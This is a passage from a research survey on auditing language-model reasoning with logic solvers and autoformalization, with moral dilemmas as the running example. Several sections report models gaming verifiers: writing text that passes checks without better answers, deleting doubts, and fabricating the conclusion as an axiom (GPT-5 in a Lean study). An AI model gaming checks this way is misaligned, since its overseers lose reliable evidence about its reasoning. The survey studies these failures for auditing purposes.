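| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 37.5% → 23.8% | 54.3% → 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5, FOLIO | 75.6% → 27.8% | 79.3% → 77.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA | 46.3% → 16.1% | 61.9% → 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5, SARA | 55.0% → 68.4% | 77.9% → 77.2% |

FOLIO contains logic problems written in natural English, and LogiQA tests logical reading comprehension. On average, the method improved both accuracy and the verifiability of the reasoning for most models, but the two were only loosely connected in individual results. Gemini 2.5's reasoning on FOLIO became far easier to verify while its accuracy fell slightly, perhaps by chance. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on LogiQA fell by more than seven points while most of its unverified steps disappeared.

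*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the check further. Its system solves grid puzzles, such as working out who owns which pet. The model makes one claim at a time, such as "Alice's pet is the cat". A program rejects claims that conflict with earlier ones and fills in whatever follows, for instance that nobody else has the cat. On 35 puzzles from a public collection, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, solved 80% this way, and 97% when the program also pointed out which open question had the fewest remaining options.

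Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting solved none of the 35 puzzles, not even those with only two houses, where random guessing would sometimes succeed. That suggests a formatting problem as well as poor reasoning. Usmanova and colleagues say their baseline results for a larger model need redoing with a corrected parser. Comparing versions of their own system is more informative. On six puzzles, each run three times, the system solved every puzzle with hints alone and 72% with checking alone. The model rarely contradicted itself, but it often got stuck without hints.

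SymStep tests for consistency but not entailment, so, as Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge, it can accept a made-up claim that fits what came before. In a puzzle with one solution, such a claim will often cause a contradiction later, but this is less likely in a moral argument. If a model invents the detail that Ana once said she never wanted to hear bad news, the rest of the story might not contradict it. The hints don't work for moral dilemmas either, because they depend on a complete list of possible answers, which a moral dilemma doesn't have.

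### Writing for the checker

All these systems return the checker's verdict to the model and have it try again. This may improve the reasoning, or it may only produce text that is easier to verify. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, when Claude revised its failed ProofWriter chains using the full feedback, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.6%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 73.7%. On SARA, the best pass rate after revision was 25.2%, up from 15.2%, while accuracy rose by only 1.4 points.

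The same pattern appeared when Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first on chains that had passed and then on pairs of passing and failing chains, to make it prefer the passing ones. On BioASQ, the second stage raised the pass rate from 22.9% to 26.8%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 79.7% to 79.4%. The share of right answers among passed chains fell from 85.5% to 83.5%, so a pass became a slightly weaker sign that the answer was right.

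An experiment by Hu and colleagues separates the effects of the two parts of their score. Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, answered 52.9% of the tax questions correctly without any checking. With the fidelity score alone, it answered 64.0% correctly, even though the share of unverified steps rose from 39.1% to 48.8%. Adding the solver's score cut unverified steps to 9.9% but left accuracy about the same, at 63.6%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy did rise by about two points with the solver, but the Llama result shows that a large increase in verified steps can come without any gain in accuracy.

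In the tax chain, for example, Claude responded to the error by deleting the untranslatable remark about jurisdiction, and the chain then passed. Feng and colleagues say the step was unnecessary, and in this case they are probably right. But deleting a doubt lets a chain pass even if the doubt was important.

The danger is greater in ethics. If a model mentions both Ana's distress and the duty to tell her the truth, and the translator turns both into strict rules, VeriCoT will label whichever comes second a contradiction, but it will pass a paragraph that mentions only one of them. Training a model to pass this check could therefore teach it to leave out one side, when most people want moral advice to consider both.

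LogicTrack's final text contains only the steps that passed its checks. The rejected steps may be better evidence of how the model first approached the question, so an auditor should keep them. One advantage of checking steps during generation rather than afterwards is that the model has the approved steps in its context when it answers. They can therefore influence the answer, though a solver can't show whether they do.

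### Bad reasoning or a bad translation

A failed check may reflect a translation error rather than a reasoning error. In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart by translating every chain of reasoning into Prolog twice. One translation follows the text closely. For the other, a language model first restates each step more strictly, spelling out its scope and hidden assumptions, and then translates the restatement.

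A component called the Self-Auditor compares the facts, constraints and conclusions in the two programs, and treats large differences as a sign of a translation error. It also makes small changes that the text allows, such as renaming a variable or relaxing a constraint. It attributes the failure to the translation if these changes remove it, and to the reasoning otherwise. For a reasoning error, the system reports the failing step along with evidence such as a counterexample or a missing premise.

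After several rounds of this process, the share of programs without errors rose from 53.4% to 81.4%. Translation errors fell from 20.1% to almost zero, but this count covered only failures of Prolog syntax. A program can run and still misrepresent the sentence it came from, so the drop is weak evidence that errors of meaning also fell.

The double translation should catch some of those errors, especially in ambiguous sentences. "We should not cause distress" might become a strict rule in one program and a defeasible one in the other, and the disagreement would alert an auditor. But the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes both translations, and if it makes the same mistake in both, the programs will agree. The system also accepts a chain if all its steps pass in either approved translation, so a faulty translation in which the steps happen to pass can hide a real gap in the reasoning.

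Cui and colleagues call a reasoning chain "faithful" if its answer is right and it has no detectable defect. On 240 hand-checked examples, SymDiag scored an F1 of 70.7 out of 100 at telling faithful chains from unfaithful ones, better than LLM judges and the other methods tested. A chain that is faithful by this definition could still be a post-hoc rationalization.

The kinds of error also changed with model size. Small models often made arithmetic mistakes and left out premises. GPT-OSS-20B, the largest of the four models whose errors Cui and colleagues compared, made few arithmetic mistakes but more often invented rules. Invented rules are easy to spot in mathematics but could be mistaken for real principles in ethics.

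### Reasoning from written rules

Law is closer to ethics than logic puzzles are, because it deals with obligations, permissions and exceptions. It also has an advantage over ethics because its rules are written down. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each task includes the relevant rules and the facts of a case. A model can answer directly or write a Prolog program that computes the answer.

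Dou and colleagues focused on subsets of especially hard cases. The best result on calculating tax was 44.4%, from OpenAI's o3, and the best F1 on housing law was about 47 out of 100. The newest model they tested was GPT-5.2, and the strongest models of late 2026 probably do better. The comparison between methods is likely to stay useful longer than the scores. Writing a program helped with housing law, where GPT-5.1 scored 46.8 with a program and worked examples but 18.4 without a program. On the yes-or-no tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0 when it answered directly, but 43.9 and 28.7 with the two ways of writing a program.

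The researchers then examined cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was encoding facts wrongly, such as a person's filing status. Very few of these failures were programming errors. A solver would not have detected most of them, because the conclusions followed logically from the wrong rules or facts in the program.

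A language model wrote the benchmark's reference programs. Dou and colleagues kept a program if it ran and gave the known answer, though people also checked a sample. A program that applies the wrong rule can still answer a yes-or-no question correctly, so some of the reference programs may contain such errors.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, compared models' and experts' translations of legal rules into a logic in which stronger rules override weaker ones. The rules came from the complaint-handling section of an Australian telecommunications code. The best set-ups, including one with o3 and one with a specially trained GPT-4o, reproduced 36 of the experts' 52 rules in full. None of the models mistook an obligation for a permission or a prohibition in this comparison.

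Most errors concerned what belonged in a rule. Under one clause, a company may close a customer's complaint only if the customer agrees or the company has met certain conditions. One faulty translation listed all the permissions but left out the general ban on closing the complaint, so each formula was correct but together they forbade nothing. Models also lost points for extra rules that the text supported but the experts had not written.

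Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. They agreed on the meaning of only about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. Their disagreement makes it doubtful that there is one correct formalization, even when everyone works from the same published law. The models' 69% doesn't show that they are more reliable than people, because it was for a different text and a different measure, and their instructions included examples in the experts' style.

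Amazon Web Services, where most of VeriCoT's authors work, sells a service that deals with this by having the customer approve the rules. The service, called Automated Reasoning checks, is part of Bedrock, a platform for building AI applications. A company uploads a document such as its leave policy, and a language model drafts logical rules from it. The company reviews and corrects the rules, and the service then tests a chatbot's answers against them. This works for a leave policy because the company wrote the policy and has the authority to decide what it means.

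Even when people agree on the rules, the logic of obligation can cause disputes. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on short inferences. Most of the models often failed to accept that what is obligatory is permitted, yet tended to accept that what is not permitted is not obligatory. The two principles are logically equivalent, so this looks like a plain inconsistency.

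Some of the test items have debatable answers. In one, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion is "You can choose to take care of your health". The answer key calls this valid. GPT-4o rejected it because "can choose to" suggests that the matter is optional, and many English speakers would agree. The key also calls the step from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie" invalid, although standard deontic logic makes it valid, as in Ross's letter example. A model marked wrong on such an item may be following a different logic or a different reading of the words.

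Ozeki and colleagues also found that subject matter affected the models' judgements of validity. On the deontic inferences, GPT-4o was right in 94.0% of cases when the sentences agreed with common sense and in 72.3% when they did not, as with "It is not obligatory to care for your children". With nonsense words it scored 87.3%. This is a concern for any checker that uses a language model to translate the text or vet the premises, because the model may check arguments with unusual conclusions more carefully than those that sound decent.

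### Who vouches for a moral premise?

The checking procedure would work on moral text without much change. A solver applies the same rules whether a predicate stands for a tax exemption or a duty of honesty. The premises are harder to justify, because ethics mostly lacks the kinds of sources that support them in law and medicine.

In Charlie's case, the rule about children under 21 comes from a document. An LLM judge can compare the premise with the text, and a person can check the judge's work in a minute. The premise about ages and birth years comes from common sense, but nobody disputes it. By contrast, no document settles "We should not cause distress", and people who understand it disagree about when it applies.

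VeriCoT would treat a moral premise as common sense, and the judge would have to decide whether to accept it, which is itself a moral judgment. If the model that wrote the argument also judges the premise, it will probably accept it, because the same values shape both steps. A different model might reject the premise, but that decision would also depend on the model's values. Either way, a procedure that looks like proof relies on a language model's unexamined moral judgment.

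Premises that restate the argument could also pass the check. LogicTrack's ban on taking premises from the question would exclude some of them, such as "it is wrong to tell Ana", but not those that make the same point in more general terms.

In a more modest use, the checker would test the logic and list the moral premises it had added, leaving the user rather than a model to accept or reject each one. The result would be conditional: if nothing outweighs Ana's distress, and causing unjustified distress is wrong, then the model ought not to tell her. Reviewing the premises takes users longer than reading a pass or fail, and some will skip the list.

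Some AI companies publish codes of conduct for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and a checker could use one in place of a statute for part of the task. If a model refuses to reveal a person's medical record and cites a privacy rule, the checker could test whether the code contains that rule and whether the refusal follows from it. The company would vouch for the premise, as Amazon's customers do for theirs. A pass would show that the reasoning complied with the code, though people could still argue about whether the code was right.

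Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built something similar for AI agents that handle medical records. They work for Sondera, a company that develops controls for AI agents. They started from a policy of 88 rules that other researchers had drafted with a language model. Those researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. In the new system, a language model translates the policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program checks the result for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and an LLM judge checks that it matches the original meaning. The finished rules block any action that breaks them.

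The rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. These runs included ordinary tasks as well as attempts to manipulate the agent, and Mondl and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents could still do useful work. A rule that blocked every change would have scored at least as well. The rules triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and ask for confirmation before changing anything. These rules are easy to formalise because they require a definite action, and a program can check whether it happened.

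Such a system can do much less with moral advice. Cedar can block an agent's use of a tool, but not what the agent says in conversation. A code of conduct also mainly governs the model's own actions. It might forbid the model to lie to its user, but it is unlikely to settle whether the user should tell Ana about her test result. Someone also has to turn words in the code such as "harm" or "respect" into formulas, and the copyright coders could rarely agree on how to do that even when working from a statute.

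## Tests of whether the formula means what the sentence said

The systems in the last two sections all depend on translating sentences into formulas, and a theorem prover doesn't check the translation. Researchers have begun to measure how often translations go wrong and how well other methods catch the errors.

### Kinds of translation error

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort the errors into four groups:

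- Mistranslation: an axiom corresponds to a sentence in the text but has a different meaning. The translator may have confused "some" with "all", reversed an "if … then", lost a "not", or used the wrong predicate, such as "loves" for "likes".
- Fabrication: an axiom corresponds to nothing in the text. In the extreme case, it is the conclusion itself.
- Omission: a premise is missing, or has lost its condition, so that "if you promised, you must go" becomes "you must go".
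- Induced contradiction: the axioms contradict one another although the text does not, and everything then follows from them.

Some of these errors prevent a proof, and others let a proof succeed when it would have failed with a faithful translation. Kim and colleagues call the second kind "formalization gaming". The definition depends only on the outcome, not on whether the model meant to cheat.

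An added premise isn't always a fabrication. GPT-4o completed the argument about the feverish patient by openly adding a premise as a revision of the explanation. The same formula would have been a fabrication if it had been listed among the axioms presented as a translation of the original text.

### Do models cheat to get a proof?

Kim and colleagues tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, for gaming on 303 logic problems from the FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval collections. Each problem has several premises in English and a conclusion. The model had to decide whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain given the premises, and support its answer with a proof in Lean.

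In the one-pass version, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. In some runs it could choose its own answer, and in others the researchers told it which answer to prove, asking for "true" in one run and "false" in another. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation can support a proof of at most one of those answers. Some prompts also tempted the model to translate unfaithfully by hinting that a literal translation might not be enough and including no example of a model admitting failure.

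Between 87% and 99% of the one-pass outputs compiled in Lean. The researchers found no systematic gaming. When the models chose their own answers, 94–98% of their "true" and "false" verdicts were correct, and when they had to prove the wrong answer, they usually reported failure. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 wrong answers from all the one-pass runs and found the translation faithful in 95 of them. The hint raised the share of unfaithful translations among the wrong answers from 16.0% to 34.7%, but the number of cases rose only from 12 to 17.

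These results are only partly reassuring, because the researchers mostly looked for unfaithful translations in cases where the answer was wrong or a model had proved both answers. They could easily have missed an unfaithful translation that led to the right answer.

In the two-stage version, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. It was then given them back and told to write the proof without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms at this stage in 107 cases. The researchers set aside two that involved faulty problems, and in 59 of the other 105 the added axiom was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after earlier proof attempts had failed. The set-up may have encouraged it, because the model couldn't go back and correct its first translation. A program can easily catch this kind of fabrication by comparing the two sets of axioms.

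DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms. Its errors were in the translation itself, where there was no earlier version to compare.

In one FOLIO problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. The expected answer is "true", but a strict proof needs a rule that connects winning in a place with winning at the event held there. GPT-5 used one predicate for winning in a location and another for winning at an event. It couldn't connect them, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated both the premise and the conclusion as the United States winning the most medals at the last Olympics, after writing in its chain of thought that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof succeeded with the answer "true", and the judge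 did not flag the translation.

Kim and colleagues count DeepSeek-R1's translation as unfaithful, but many English speakers would also take "in Tokyo" to mean "at the Tokyo games". This is still a problem for an auditor, because the model made an inference while translating, before the prover had anything to check. The inference was harmless here, but in a moral argument it could be the disputed step, for example if a translator turned "the patient refused" into "the patient made an autonomous decision to refuse".

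The judge also missed more obvious errors. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. When the researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six errors it had missed.

### Translators that correct the argument

Most tests of autoformalization start from correct statements. An auditor also has to translate bad reasoning, and the translation has to preserve its errors. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems. GPT-5.2 planted a small error in a copy of each step. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried both to prove and to refute each translation.

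The researchers distinguish three failures:

- Error induction: a valid step becomes a false formula.
- Silent correction: an invalid step becomes a true formula.
- Semantic drift: the formula is true or false as it should be, but its meaning has changed in some other way.

A prover can detect the first two but not the third. A translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would get a perfect score. The benchmark's overall score is therefore only a lower bound on unfaithfulness:

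- lower bound = ½ × (share of valid steps whose translation the prover refuted) + ½ × (share of invalid steps whose translation it proved) + (share of all steps with no usable translation)

A high score shows that a translator is often unfaithful, but a translator with a low score may be too. The score is also meaningful only if the planted errors are real. On average, three LLM judges considered 97.8% of them effective, and people who checked a sample of 219 agreed with one of the judges in 95.9% of cases.

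All four specialised translators in the test often corrected errors silently. One of them, Goedel, was the best of the four at keeping valid steps valid, but it had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is a side effect of training such systems to produce correct Lean code. Four general-purpose models did this less often, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had better overall scores than Goedel on every set. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which told the general-purpose models not to correct mistakes. The paper mentions no such instruction for the specialised ones.

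The published examples show several ways for an error to disappear:

- One step claimed that 2 × 54 = 118. The translator StepFun wrote a theorem with the correct answer, 108.
- Another step gave the length of a line segment as 12 units when the right answer was 13. GPT-5.2 dropped the geometry and wrote "12 = 12".
- A third claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 45. The translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise was impossible and the false conclusion followed from it.
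- A fourth claimed that a customer's change equals the amount paid plus the total cost. Claude Opus 4.7 added this equation as a premise and stated it again as the conclusion.

Only StepFun made a correction in the ordinary sense, but in all four cases the prover accepted a formula that was supposed to represent a mistake.

Silent correction is the worst of these faults for an auditor because it makes a faulty step pass, and few people examine a step that has passed. Error induction causes a false alarm, which a person can recognize by looking at the flagged step.

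Suppose a model writes, "Lies often hurt people, and it is wrong to hurt people, so this lie is wrong." The conclusion doesn't follow, because this lie might hurt nobody. If the translator drops "often", the first premise becomes "all lies hurt people" and the argument becomes valid, which hides the gap the audit was supposed to find. Since only flawed arguments can benefit from this kind of silent correction, it also makes models that reason badly look more like models that reason well.

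Researchers could run the same kind of test on moral arguments, because planting a logical flaw doesn't require knowing the right moral answer. They could take an argument that everyone agrees is valid, change "all" to "most" or delete a premise, and see whether the translation becomes invalid too.

### Ways to check a translation

If an expert has written a correct formula for a sentence, a solver can test whether a new translation is equivalent to it. Moral text rarely comes with such a formula, so an auditor needs a method that works without one.

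The simplest test is to have a language model translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. This is easy to do, but a model that writes fluent English may restore a condition that the formula left out, which would hide the error.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, test a formula by its consequences. A language model reads the original sentence and proposes statements that should follow from it and others that should not. A prover checks whether the formula implies the first group but not the second. In one example, the sentence is that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, but the translation omits "closed". The translation therefore implies that 1/x, which is continuous on the interval between 0 and 1 without its endpoints, is also uniformly continuous there. This is false, which reveals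 that the translation is missing a condition.

The table shows how many faulty translations each method caught when it wrongly flagged about 3% of the good ones (2% for the first row).

| Method | Faulty translations caught |
|---|---|
| Checking that the code compiles | 11.4% |
| Checking that the formula is provable | 41.2% |
| Translating back | 58.9% |
| One LLM judge | 63.3% |
| Probing consequences | 89.6% |

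Most of these faults came from fixed rules, such as swapping two quantifiers, and Mohammad and Sheikh designed their probes to find faults of the same kinds. On 384 translations with natural errors, their method still agreed with human experts more closely than an LLM judge did. The paper reports 2,183 test pairs, but its table adds up to 2,132, and its abstract mistakenly gives the 41.2% as the result for compiling.

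Probing can also miss a mistranslation. It accepted a formula about monoids, a more general kind of structure, as a translation of a sentence about groups, because every probe gave the expected result. And it cannot show that the original sentence has only one meaning.

For moral text, probing would mean asking what the writer is committed to. A writer who thinks doctors may tell a patient about a serious diagnosis probably didn't mean "we should not cause distress" as a strict rule.

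Another approach is to require two LLM judges to agree. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, accepted a translation of a mathematical statement only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. On 59 randomly chosen statements, the rule's verdict matched that of the majority of three human reviewers 54 times (91.5%). The majority confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections.

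Gemini, the second judge, added little. It accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the two models don't provide independent judgments, even though they come from different companies.

Zhang and colleagues also gave a translator Lean's error messages and let it try again. The share of translations that compiled rose by 49.3 percentage points, but almost half of that gain, 22.1 points, came from translations that the judges rejected. Any system that revises its formulas until a program accepts them may likewise end up with formulas that don't mean what the sentence said.

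With better translators, the judge becomes the main source of error. GPT-5.2, judging alone, accepted 83% of the statements translated by each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 translations that compiled, but two other AI reviews, combined into one verdict, found real translation errors in only 4 of them. That count may be low, since the same procedure had missed about one in six errors that people had identified, and Claude Opus 5.5, one of the translators, did part of the reviewing. But Lean also proved that the two translations in each of nine pairs were equivalent, though GPT-5.2 had graded them differently. This is evidence of inconsistent judging, and it doesn't rely on any reviewer.

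A judge's rejections are less reliable when bad translations are rare. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are right, but if only 1% are bad, that falls to 8%.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could locate the faults in a formula as well as judge the whole. The models had to link each phrase of a mathematical statement to the part of the formula that expresses it, and mark the links that don't match. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models. The overall verdicts derived from its links were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But its F1 score for finding individual defects was only 47.8%, and it found every defect in just 34.3% of the faulty items.

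The researchers also removed the surrounding text from some items, which left 85 translations that were right on one reading of the statement and wrong on another. GPT-6 Astra identified the answer as open in only 28.2% of these, but it judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time when the researchers supplied the context for each reading.

A model can also learn to grade translations. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, trained one on translations that the solver Z3 had compared with a reference formula. The trained grader needs only the original text and the translation. They report its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen good translation above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. The grader scored 0.961 on problems like those in its training, but only 0.830 on FOLIO and 0.642 on LogicNLI, another collection of logic problems.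 Translating back scored 0.578 in a related test, though that figure, like Mohammad and Sheikh's for the same method, comes from researchers promoting an alternative.

Singh and colleagues compared the grader with an LLM judge on a set of contested translations. The grader was much better at predicting whether a translation was equivalent to the reference formula (0.907 against 0.654), but worse at predicting whether a panel of language models considered it right (0.679 against 0.778). Matching a reference formula is therefore a different skill from matching what readers understand, and most moral sentences have no reference formula to learn from.

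The newest method, from Acar and Goldweber's *Safe Autoformalization* (November 2026), uses several candidate formulas rather than looking for a single correct one. A language model writes the candidates, and a solver arranges them in an "entailment graph" from stronger to weaker. In one of their examples, the rule is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A strong candidate requires a particular security protocol and a signed token, a weaker one requires only the protocol, and the weakest accepts any valid credentials.

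A language model then compares neighbouring candidates. It decides whether the extra cases allowed by the next weaker formula would still satisfy the rule, and whether the rule guarantees what the next stronger formula adds. These decisions bracket the sentence's meaning between stronger and weaker formulas. Any formula at the strong end is safe to enforce, because whatever satisfies it also satisfies the rule, and any at the weak end is safe to rely on, because the rule guarantees it. The cases in between remain ambiguous.

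Experts reviewed 20 cases involving security properties of Amazon's cloud services. This method never chose an unsafe formula in those cases, while picking the most common candidate was unsafe in 25% of them. A check of 152 further statements found at least three unsafe choices. Acar and Goldweber prove that the method is safe if the language model never wrongly approves a step, but that isn't guaranteed. The graph replaces one large judgment about meaning with several smaller ones, which are also easier for a person to review.

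### What does "harm" mean?

All the tests in this section used mathematics, logic problems or security rules. Their error rates may not carry over to moral text, where people more often disagree about what a sentence means. The legal coders in the previous section disagreed about most rules in a published statute, and everyday moral language is less precise than a statute.

Suppose Ana's test shows a serious illness that doctors can treat if she starts soon. A model writes: "You should not harm Ana, and telling her would devastate her, so you should not tell her." The first clause has at least two defensible translations, where a stands for any way of treating Ana:

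- Reading A: ∀a(Distress(a) → Forbidden(a)). Whatever distresses Ana is forbidden.
- Reading B: ∀a(WorseOff(a) → Forbidden(a)). Whatever leaves Ana worse off than she would otherwise have been is forbidden.

Reading A fits the rest of the sentence, which gives Ana's devastation as the harm. Reading B is close to a common philosophical definition of harm. Both treat "should not" as a strict ban, to keep the example to one ambiguous word. The remaining premises are the same either way:

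1. Distress(tell)
2. WorseOff(silent)
3. ¬(Forbidden(tell) ∧ Forbidden(silent))

Line 2 holds because silence would delay Ana's treatment. Line 3 holds if telling her and staying silent are the only options and at least one of them is permitted.

With reading A, line 1 gives Forbidden(tell), so the model's conclusion follows. With reading B, line 2 gives Forbidden(silent), and line 3 then gives ¬Forbidden(tell), which contradicts the model's conclusion. The premises are consistent in both cases and the solver makes no mistake, so whether the conclusion passes depends on which reading the translator chose.

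"Respect" is similarly ambiguous. "Respect Ana's wishes" can mean doing what she wants or giving her wishes serious weight, which still allows overruling them.

One possible standard for a correct translation is what the writer meant. We could ask the model what it meant by "harm", but its answer might be whichever reading makes its argument work. Its use of the word elsewhere would be better evidence. If its other answers include the claim that a painful but necessary injection does not harm a patient, reading A is probably wrong.

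Another possible standard is what readers would take the sentence to mean, since they act on the advice. But readers may disagree, and a formula that matches the majority's reading would still misrepresent the others'. A company could instead define "harm" in its code of conduct, but this would settle the word's meaning only for arguments that rely on the code.

A charitable translator would choose reading A, because it makes the argument valid. But a translator that always chooses the reading that makes the argument valid will hide the same flaws as one that silently corrects errors, and when a sentence is ambiguous, it may be impossible to tell whether the translator has interpreted it charitably or corrected it.

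I don't expect any of these standards to settle every case, so an auditor should often keep more than one formula. The auditor can adapt Acar and Goldweber's bracket by adding a formula weaker than either reading, which forbids only what both distresses Ana and leaves her worse off. If a conclusion follows from this formula, it follows on both readings. Here it doesn't, because the premises don't imply that telling Ana would leave her worse off. The auditor can then report that the conclusion follows if harm means distress but not if it means being worse off, and ask the model which sense its argument used. This shortcut depends on classical logic. With defeasible rules, the auditor would have to check each reading separately.

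The method also depends on somebody noticing the ambiguity. GPT-6 Astra usually failed to notice ambiguity in mathematics. A translator with the same weakness would choose a meaning for "harm" without mentioning it, and the report would look as certain as if the word had only one meaning.

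## Studies that look for contradictions in models' moral answers

An auditor can also compare several answers from the same model. If one answer forbids an act that another permits, at least one of them is wrong, and the auditor can tell this without knowing the right moral answer. But comparing answers makes translation harder, because the auditor has to decide whether a word such as "harm" or "respect" means the same thing in both.

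### Three framings of the same dilemma

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, made comparisons of this kind with four scenarios:

- Lie to a dying mother with dementia, who wakes each morning asking for her dead husband, or tell her the truth.
- Spend a library budget on busy branches or on small ones.
- Fund pain relief for ten terminally ill children or a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year.
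- Dismiss an employee who has repeatedly broken the rules, or make an exception because he is sorry and is going through a hard time.

They wrote nine prompts for each scenario, three based on duties (deontology), three on outcomes (utilitarianism) and three on character (virtue ethics). Each prompt described the scenario, gave a one-sentence argument and ended with "Is this morally correct?" Three small open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) each answered all 36 prompts, which gave 108 answers.

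Software agents built on Google's Gemini, together with human annotators, turned each answer into a list of formulas in modal logic, which has operators for possibility, necessity and obligation. The researchers then compared, in pairs, the three lists for each combination of model, scenario and ethical school. The table shows how many pairs they judged to conflict.

| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
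|---|---|---|---|
| Mother with dementia | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Library | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Hospital | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Employee | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All four | 9 of 36 (25%) | 7 of 36 (19%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |

The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from the mother with dementia under deontology, where seven of nine pairs were contradictory. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs were contradictory, or 18%. The paper gives averages of 22% for utilitarianism and 13.75% for virtue ethics, but the individual results in its tables average 19% and 8%.

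### Are the seven conflicts contradictions?

Llama produced three of the seven. One of its answers ended by stating that the moral correctness of the lie depends on motivations and consequences. Another stated that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on considering the long-term consequences. The researchers' formulas for these two statements, and what they derived from them, are:

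1. M ↔ B
2. M ↔ O(W ∧ E)
3. B ↔ O(W ∧ E), from 1 and 2

Here M is "the choice is morally correct", B is "motivations and consequences form the basis of the decision", W is "honesty is weighed against protecting her" and E is "long-term consequences are considered". The double arrow means "if and only if". Nokhiz and colleagues count the pair as inconsistent because line 3 equates a fact with an obligation, and the two don't mean the same thing.

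But the double arrow requires only that two sentences are both true or both false, not that they mean the same thing. "You ought to leave the building if and only if the fire alarm is ringing" links a duty to a fact and could easily be true. Line 3 is true whenever the decision rests on motivations and consequences and there is an obligation to weigh honesty against harm. Lines 1 and 2 are therefore consistent. To contradict itself, Llama would have had to call the choice correct in one answer and incorrect in the other, and it did neither.

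The formulas also misrepresent the English. "Whether we have the picnic depends on the weather" doesn't mean that we will have it if and only if there is weather. We can add that it also depends on who brings the food without contradicting ourselves.

The other four pairs don't contain a proved contradiction either. Mistral wrote in one answer that respecting the mother's right to the truth is essential, and in another that telling the truth may be seen as a duty. "It may be a duty" is weaker than "it is a duty", and both can be true. A third answer from Mistral made the morality of the lie depend on individual values, which is hard to reconcile with the universal duty of truthfulness in its first answer. But the formula for this third answer is another "if and only if" that is consistent with everything else on the two lists.

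Both of GPT-OSS's conflicts are about what moral theories imply. In one answer it wrote that a strict Kantian ethic would condemn any lie, and in another that Kantian ethics can allow one when a patient lacks capacity. These are different accounts of Kant, but both formulas begin with "if Kantian ethics applies", so both are true if it doesn't apply. The other conflict has the same form, with "a strict deontological rule" in place of Kantian ethics. On the user's question itself, all three answers leaned towards allowing the lie.

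As printed, then, the formulas in each of the seven pairs can all be true together.

### An obligation against a permission

The library example comes closer to a contradiction. In reply to one utilitarian framing, Llama called sending resources to small rural branches a morally correct decision. In reply to another, it wrote that favouring the busy branches could be considered morally justifiable. With D for "fund the small branches" and E for "favour the busy branches", the researchers' argument needs these steps:

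1. OD
2. Doing E rules out doing D
3. O¬E, from 1 and 2
4. PE
5. ¬O¬E, from 4

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. That would be a stronger result than a clash between two duties, which some deontic logics allow. But the proof depends on three things that Llama didn't write.

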